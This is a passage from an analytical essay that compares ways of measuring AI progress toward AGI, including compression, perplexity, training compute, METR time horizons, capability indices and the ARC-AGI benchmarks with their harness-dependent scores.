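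Even with an agreed language, this would be a strange unit for measuring progress toward AGI. An environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, about as much information as a line or two of text, gets a weight of around 10<sup>−301</sup>. A job in an insurance office would take far more bits to describe. Complicated environments can still matter collectively because there are so many of them, but an agent could learn all the work in one office without noticeably changing its score.

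Legg and Joel Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. They instead tested simple learning programs on randomly generated environments, the kind of testing Tim Tyler recommended to Goertzel that year. Goertzel replied that different ways of generating the tests would favour different systems, an objection that also applies to the exact measure.

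### Compression and the Hutter Prize

Compression offers a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The size of a compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it is an upper limit on the length of the data's shortest description. The Hutter Prize, started in 2006, applies this idea to text from Wikipedia.

Good compression requires good prediction. If a program gives the next piece of text a probability of 1/2, it can store that piece in one bit, but if it gives a probability of 1/1,024, it needs ten bits. Knowing grammar, facts and how people behave helps with prediction, which is why Hutter regards compression as a test of intelligence.

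The contest's history fits the first part of Goertzel's 2011 objection, that tricks could bring small gains. The one-gigabyte version started from a record of about 117 million bytes, and contestants had cut it to 111 million by late 2024. They made this 5% gain by refining statistical compressors, work that probably contributed very little to AGI.

Results from outside the contest fall in the middle range that Goertzel thought might be empty. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that the model Chinchilla could shrink the same gigabyte to 8.3% of its size, compared with 11.1% for the prize record. Two smaller versions reached 10.2% and 11.3%. Chinchilla itself takes up 140 gigabytes and had probably seen much of the text in training, but the results improve steadily with model size. It is harder to tell whether better prediction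 also means that a model is closer to AGI.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that intelligence largely does grow as a single quantity. He wrote that developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He published prediction scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories use such scores to agree on limits that they would not train past until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

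Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Raschka explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). For each token in a text, the examiner takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it, and drops the minus sign. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, or loss. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the numbers are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. The perplexity is *e*<sup>1.03</sup>, or 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

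OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know which. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning that the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a fair coin toss.

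These numbers give a model's current position and a possible starting point, but no endpoint. A model with a loss of 0.76 would have come 79% of the way from GPT-3.5 to AGI if AGI corresponded to a loss of 0.70, but only 47% if it corresponded to 0.50. The endpoint can't be a loss of zero, because no mind could foresee every choice a programmer makes.

Human performance doesn't work as the endpoint either. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token of ordinary text. A scale that put 100% at the human level of prediction would imply that machines had reached AGI years ago, before they could hold a sensible conversation.

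The speed of improvement is easier to estimate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The change may be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and notes that the company admits to having little test data. Mowshowitz himself doubts that this explains the acceleration.

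Mowshowitz also observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scored 6 points higher than GPT-4 in mathematics and 7 points higher in on-the-spot reasoning on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. A measure of general intelligence should have reflected some of that improvement.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can greatly increase what it can do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. The table shows some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's internal index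 of capability.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is only third in capability. The models fall in a different order in each column, so no choice of zero, unit or endpoint can make the loss scale match capability. Kaplan also warns that developers can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test. A limit on loss alone would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

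One possible defence of Pachocki's theory is that pretraining creates potential that later training draws out, and that GPT-4.5 had less of its potential drawn out than o3. But loss would then measure what a model could become, while a progress fraction is supposed to describe what it can already do.

Comparing companies is harder still, because each tests its models on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models assign a passage the same probability, for a total loss of 100, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that divides it into 125 has a loss of 0.8. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference. The Hutter Prize avoids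 it by counting bytes.

The measure has faults, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. A model that answers every question on a test can't improve its score, but it can nearly always get better at predicting some text.

### Distance in computing power

Another way to place a system on a single curve is to count the arithmetic operations used to train it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this method in a draft report on *biological anchors*. Her endpoint was transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing the training with processes that had produced human intelligence.

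The comparison starts from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Growing up takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, so one human lifetime of learning comes to about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed about 10<sup>41</sup> operations over the course of evolution. Her other four anchors fell in between. Three of them assumed that a neural network about as large as the brain would learn like the networks of 2020, but differed on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance.

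Cotra used her anchors to forecast a date, but they can also serve as endpoints for a progress fraction measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose progress starts with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Training it took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

| Endpoint | GPT-3 (2020) | A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
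|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, 10<sup>24</sup> | 92% | 132% |
| All of evolution, 10<sup>41</sup> | 25% | 36% |

GPT-3's progress was therefore either nearly complete or barely begun, depending on which biological process is the right comparison. Cotra handled this uncertainty by giving each anchor a probability. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

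The forecasts predicted slower progress than has occurred, largely because algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed. She expected the computing power needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold every year. Over five years, halving every two and a half years brings the endpoint 0.6 orders of magnitude closer, while a sixfold fall every year brings it 3.9 orders of magnitude closer.

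Raw computing power is therefore a poor measure of recent progress. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including those that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023. The best models of 2026 could do far more than GPT-4, but they were trained with less than ten times as many operations.

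The success of these models is evidence against the highest anchors but doesn't refute them. Someone who thinks today's systems still lack something fundamental can believe that finding it will take a search that uses as much computation as evolution did. For that person, 36% may still be too high.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

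P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>]

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *b* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This *h* is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

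*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Converting a horizon into a progress fraction requires an endpoint. One natural choice is a task that takes a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours. The table shows the progress toward that endpoint at a 27-hour horizon.

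| What counts as equal progress | Starting point | Fraction covered |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra hour | 0 hours | 1.4% |
| Each doubling | 1 hour | 43% |
| Each doubling | 1 minute | 63% |
| Each doubling | 1 second | 73% |

The first figure is 27/2,000. The third uses minutes and is log 1,620 / log 120,000. A 27-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours after only 6.2 more doublings. At the current pace, that would take a little under two years, whether the model's present progress is scored as 1.4% or 73%.

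All these figures require success only half the time, which would be a low standard for an employee. METR's report on GPT-5 gave an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Counted in doublings from one minute, GPT-5 had covered 42% of the way to a working year at 50% success, but 28% at 80% success. If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours had the same ratio between its two horizons, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, and its fraction would fall from 63% to 49%.

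Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. This is below the one-minute starting point, so the progress fraction is negative. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The extrapolation is therefore shaky, but it shows how strongly the percentage depends on the required reliability.

Doublings may not be equal steps, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes counts as no progress, the 63% falls to 52%.

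The measurements are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions about human completion times, but that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. For a 27-hour horizon, that would put the fraction anywhere from 56% to 70%. METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, although the high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate.

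Cotra, who now works at METR, raises a more basic objection to the endpoint. She argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that very few tasks inherently take a year. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but they can split a month-long project, and nearly always one that takes years. If AI agents could divide any large project cleanly, a horizon of about 80 hours might be enough for projects of any size. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then be 87% of the way there, counting doublings from one minute. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing it well may take months.

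Her forecasts show how hard the curve is to extrapolate. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, but METR used different and harder tasks, so we still can't tell which forecast was better.

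### Capability indices

A statistical index can combine many tests without first converting them into human time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the method of Ho and colleagues. They assume that each model has one capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. Leaving aside points from guessing, the expected score is

score = 1 / [1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>]

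A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, nearly zero when it is far below and nearly 100% when it is far above. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. This lets Ho and colleagues compare about 200 models across around 40 benchmarks, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would change no predicted score. Doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. The best models improved by about 0.6 a year in the original paper's units. The public index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at about 154.

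A progress fraction stays the same under such changes of scale, as long as the method's assumptions hold, but calculating it requires a starting score and a score for AGI. Suppose progress starts at 130, the index's value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro is then 80% of the way to AGI if AGI is at 160, and 34% of the way if it is at 200. The index provides no basis for choosing between 160 and 200.

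Having people take the same benchmarks would not solve the problem, because the index assumes that every test-taker finds the same benchmarks hard. That is roughly true of models built in similar ways. But most adults can easily read a clock and can't answer graduate-level chemistry questions, while for many models it is the other way round. A person's clock-reading score would imply a high capability and their chemistry score a low one, so no single value of *C* would fit both.

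Indices are better at detecting changes in the speed of progress, which requires neither a zero point nor an endpoint. Epoch AI finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, and dates the change to April 2024. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months. They call the assumption of a single capability "over-simplified" but useful.

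### One number and uneven abilities

Models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, which is a problem for the theory. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a model had a 27-hour horizon on software and one a thousand times shorter in another field, it would have covered 63% of the way to a working year in software and 4% in the other field.

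Judgement seems to be one of AI models' weak areas. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

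*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader case with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. An extrapolation from index scores gave the best model of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, but the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Measured in doublings from one minute, 26.7 hours is 63% of the way to a working year, and 12 minutes is 21%.

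Much of this gap comes from how the comparison was made. When Naam compared the same models, the ratio at OpenAI fell from 133 to 33. The extrapolation also looks far too high compared with METR's own later measurements, which found a horizon of at most 27 hours at only 50% success. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. But even a much smaller gap would mean that performance on tidy tasks with checkable answers overstates what models can do in an ordinary job.

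Uneven ability is compatible with a weaker version of the theory. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, although the horizons differed. One growing quantity could be raising all the horizons at once, each from a different starting level. That quantity would measure growth well, but no single value of it would mark the human level, because machines would reach that level in different fields at different times. If horizons in every field doubled every 3.6 months, a field with a horizon a thousand times shorter would be about three years behind.

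That estimate assumes that every field advances at the same speed, and there is reason to doubt that. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. The reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3 shows that two stages of training can push different measures of ability in different directions. If developers keep getting most of their gains from reinforcement learning, the lag in fields that depend on judgement could grow well beyond three years, even while the horizon on software tasks keeps doubling.

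## Intelligence as efficient learning

Reinforcement learning gives a model an enormous amount of practice. A model that scores higher afterwards may have become a better learner or may just have practiced more, and the score doesn't show which. François Chollet, then at Google, thought AI researchers had been confusing the two for decades. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is only the output of intelligence, and that intelligence itself is how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

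### Buying skill

Chollet objected to ordinary tests because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. He imagined a program that stores situations along with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations from any one video game, it could play that game well, but it would be no better prepared for a different one.

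His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Skill at chess is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine, because a person must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. Chollet concluded that a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. A robot that makes coffee after its makers prepared it specifically for that task may therefore be no closer to AGI.

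His formal definition turns the argument into a ratio. It averages over many tasks and weights them, but the core of what each task contributes is

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts to learn the task, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the system must work out beyond what its training provides. All three are measured relative to the amount of information in a solution.

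Suppose the two coffee robots from the start of the report become equally skilled and the difficulty is 0.6 for both. The robot with the database has priors of 0.9 and experience of 0.1, so its ratio is 0.6. The robot that learned in people's homes has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.1, so its ratio is 2, more than three times as high. If their training had already contained the whole solution, the difficulty would be zero and so would both ratios.

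Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them with Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did in their measure. But he rejects averaging over every possible environment. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb mountains but would not survive on Venus, and Chollet thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited sense. He therefore uses humans as the reference point. His test series now defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

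This theory also conflicts with the list of abilities. Chollet would leave out abilities that people gain through experience, such as reading and writing, because a system that learns efficiently should pick them up easily. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which people mostly acquire by study.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable, because a mathematician who learns new fields slowly but eventually proves great theorems is not obviously less intelligent than one who learns quickly but never gets beyond the textbook.

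### From puzzles to games

Since Chollet couldn't compute his ratio, he designed a test meant to keep its denominator small. ARC-AGI-1, which he published with the 2019 paper, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and the difference between inside and outside.

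In one puzzle, green lines run across a black background. In the "after" grids, some black cells have turned yellow. A person soon sees that these are the cells the green lines enclose. A person can learn only from the examples that green cells touching just at their corners still form a closed wall. The next puzzle has an unrelated rule, so remembering this one doesn't help.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as the first version but needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, runs the tests and the contests around them.

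ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 games, of which 25 are public. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover that and how to win. The designers also checked for games that were too similar, meaning that a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

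### Scoring against people

ARC-AGI-3's score for a level compares the number of actions an AI system needed, *a*, with a baseline, *h*, which is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try. The score is

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 12 scores 69%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median to save money, so anything slower gets nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

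The squaring is a choice of unit. A system that always takes twice as many actions as people scores 25% with it and would score 50% without it. ARC Prize wanted to separate systems close to the human level from those well below it, which is a good reason to square, but it isn't evidence that a system scoring 25% has covered a quarter of the distance to the human level rather than half.

It is also unclear which score should count as human-level. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. If the score measured the fraction of progress toward human-level intelligence, the average tester would be less than halfway there.

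Counting actions captures only part of Chollet's ratio. The count measures a system's experience within the game, but not what it learned during years of training or how much thinking it does between actions. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that human-like efficiency is useful evidence of good reasoning but does not define it. A player who makes extra moves to check a theory may understand the game better than one who guesses correctly.

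### The results

Scores on the first version stayed low for years. In the first public contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did little to raise scores. In 2024, the winning method adjusted a model on each puzzle's examples before the model answered, and scored 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation.

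ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for AI systems for about a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Commercial models were not far ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% that December, according to ARC Prize. By early June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

The leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. A small specialised network had scored 12.58% on an early preview the year before, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The table combines the launch scores with later ones from ARC Prize's results page and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

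| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | early July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | late July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

On average, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as the median human, and it needed fewer on 96% of levels. Both figures come from a run at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run. However, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

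Small systems have also caught up on the older puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with a system that ran without internet access. Faisal mentions a more surprising entry, a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2. It scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, almost as much as Claude Opus 4.5 had scored a year earlier on another set of the puzzles. Hardly anyone would say the two were equally close to AGI.

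ARC Prize itself suspects that some of the skill models show on its first two tests comes from training on similar puzzles. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, such as 3 for green, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used this code correctly in its reasoning during a test in which nobody had explained it. A model can also generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, which leaves it little to work out on the real ones. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ more from the public ones to make this harder, but an outsider can't rule out such training without knowing what data a model was trained on.

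### A poor gauge of distance

If the scores were fractions of progress toward AGI, AI would have been 0.5% of the way there in March 2026 and 99.9% of the way six months later. Part of that jump came from the change of harness, but the best score with the standard harness also rose by 7 points from March to early July, by 55 over the next two months and by 18 over the two months after that.

Ho and colleagues' formula implies that a test can behave this way even if ability grows steadily, because scores rise steeply only when ability is near the test's difficulty. The design of ARC-AGI-3 probably makes the rise steeper. A system that completes only the first of five levels can earn at most 7% for that game, and the squaring and the action limit remove most of the credit for slow progress.

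The games may also give little credit for partial understanding, in which case a model close to understanding them would score almost the same as one far from it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by two models that scored under half a percent. The models often noticed what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusions from it about how the game worked. After Astra's success, ARC Prize remarked that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

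### Where the system ends

The table's two columns describe the same models, so a progress fraction based on the table depends on what counts as the system. The dispute began in July 2026, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn, without its earlier plans.

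OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with automatic summaries. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the 25 public games, including those with the NVIDIA harness from the discussion of workarounds.

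| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, older material summarised | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's harness | 85.1% |
| Zeng and colleagues' harness | 95.4% |

The last figure is slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, the model went from far below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester to far above it without any change to its weights.

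ARC Prize answered that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reports. It also had evidence that some harnesses carry their makers' knowledge into the test. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses after they had seen only three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

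Chollet's 2019 paper suggests a way to decide which software to count. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution into a program, the intelligence belongs to the engineer. By the same reasoning, a score achieved with a harness full of strategies for grid games partly measures the people who wrote the harness, while a score achieved with one that would be equally useful for booking flights does not. Software that preserves a model's reasoning between moves is of the second kind. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter scores seem the fairer comparison with human players. However, the human testers had no notepad or programming tools, which is a reason not to compare them with systems that write code.

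The standard harness is still useful because it tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and it now publishes both scores. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning set to "none". Keeping earlier reasoning evidently improved scores more than reasoning for longer did. The harness also affects the ranking, as Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra with one harness and trails it with the other.

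The meaning of "the model alone" also changes over time. Outsiders first prompted existing models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do so. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that the best harness ideas will keep moving into models in this way. For now, much of a system's performance can still come from outside the model, as Frieder (2026) shows in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. He scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model on a single graphics card, and attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any one component.

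### Does each new version move the goal?

When OpenAI announced Astra, it wrote that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalization but did not accept it as AGI. It had said from the start that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games are small, predictable worlds with a definite way to win. Gary Marcus agreed, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

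To a sceptic, the goal seems to move whenever somebody reaches it. Machines solved the first version of ARC-AGI, and ARC Prize made a second, then a third, and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The writer Pamela McCorduck had noticed the pattern decades earlier. Each time a computer did something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking.

Chollet replied in 2019 that the critics were usually right that the machine wasn't intelligent. Writing the chess program had taken intelligence, and people mistook the program for the process that produced it. His definition of intelligence has stayed the same since then, while the tests have changed. ARC Prize says the tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it admits is a moving target. On this view, once AI systems do well on one version, a new one is needed to test for what they still lack.

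The series has a reasonable record of finding such gaps. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose during years of growth in language models, then jumped with the first models that reasoned at length, which did turn out to be a major advance. But before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, its makers wrongly expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people, whereas Astra needed fewer.

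But on this reply, the scores no longer measure distance. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so each new version starts with low scores by design. The 0.5% score in March 2026 showed that ARC Prize had found a weakness, but not how large it was compared with everything machines could already do. An observer who always quotes the newest version will therefore place AI near the beginning every time, however much it has improved.

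Chollet did offer a fixed endpoint in late 2024, when he said that AGI will have arrived once nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This can't produce a percentage, because nobody knows how many such tasks remain to be found. It would at least give the series a natural end, provided that the tasks stay easy for ordinary people. That may change with ARC-AGI-4, which according to Faisal will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. The goal will be where it was in 2019 if ordinary volunteers can do these tasks, but if only unusually inventive people can, the sceptic's charge will be correct, and a low score will no longer show that a system falls short of the typical human.

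## Generality as a share of tasks

Nobody can count the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, but governments keep lists of the tasks people are paid to do. O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor, breaks about 900 occupations down into roughly 19,000 tasks. If generality is simply breadth, a system's progress toward AGI is the share of tasks on such a list that it can do.

### Jobs, landscapes and skills

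Nils Nilsson proposed this measure in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). In his employment test, progress is the fraction of jobs ordinarily done by people that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson hoped for a single system that would start with modest abilities and learn any job, as people do, rather than a separate program for every job. But a thousand specialised programs get the same score as one general system that does the same thousand jobs.

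The best-known picture of this idea comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), who in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* described human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorization lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century.

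In this picture, the percentage of land under water can differ from how far the sea has risen toward the highest peak. Suppose the land consists of ten equal plots, the highest peak is 10 metres, and the sea has risen 3 metres. If only two plots are still above water, the sea covers 80 percent of the land but has risen 30 percent of the way to the top. The share of tasks an AI system can do corresponds to the area under water, but the work still to do depends on how high the remaining land is.

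The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason to think that minds are built this way. In a 2008 online debate with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that a mind's power comes mostly from a large amount of knowledge and many separate skills, and much less from its overall design. On this view, developers add skills gradually, and no single discovery provides all the rest. This is nearly the opposite of Goertzel and Wigmore's view, since it implies that a system with 60% of the skills should be able to do about 60% of the tasks.

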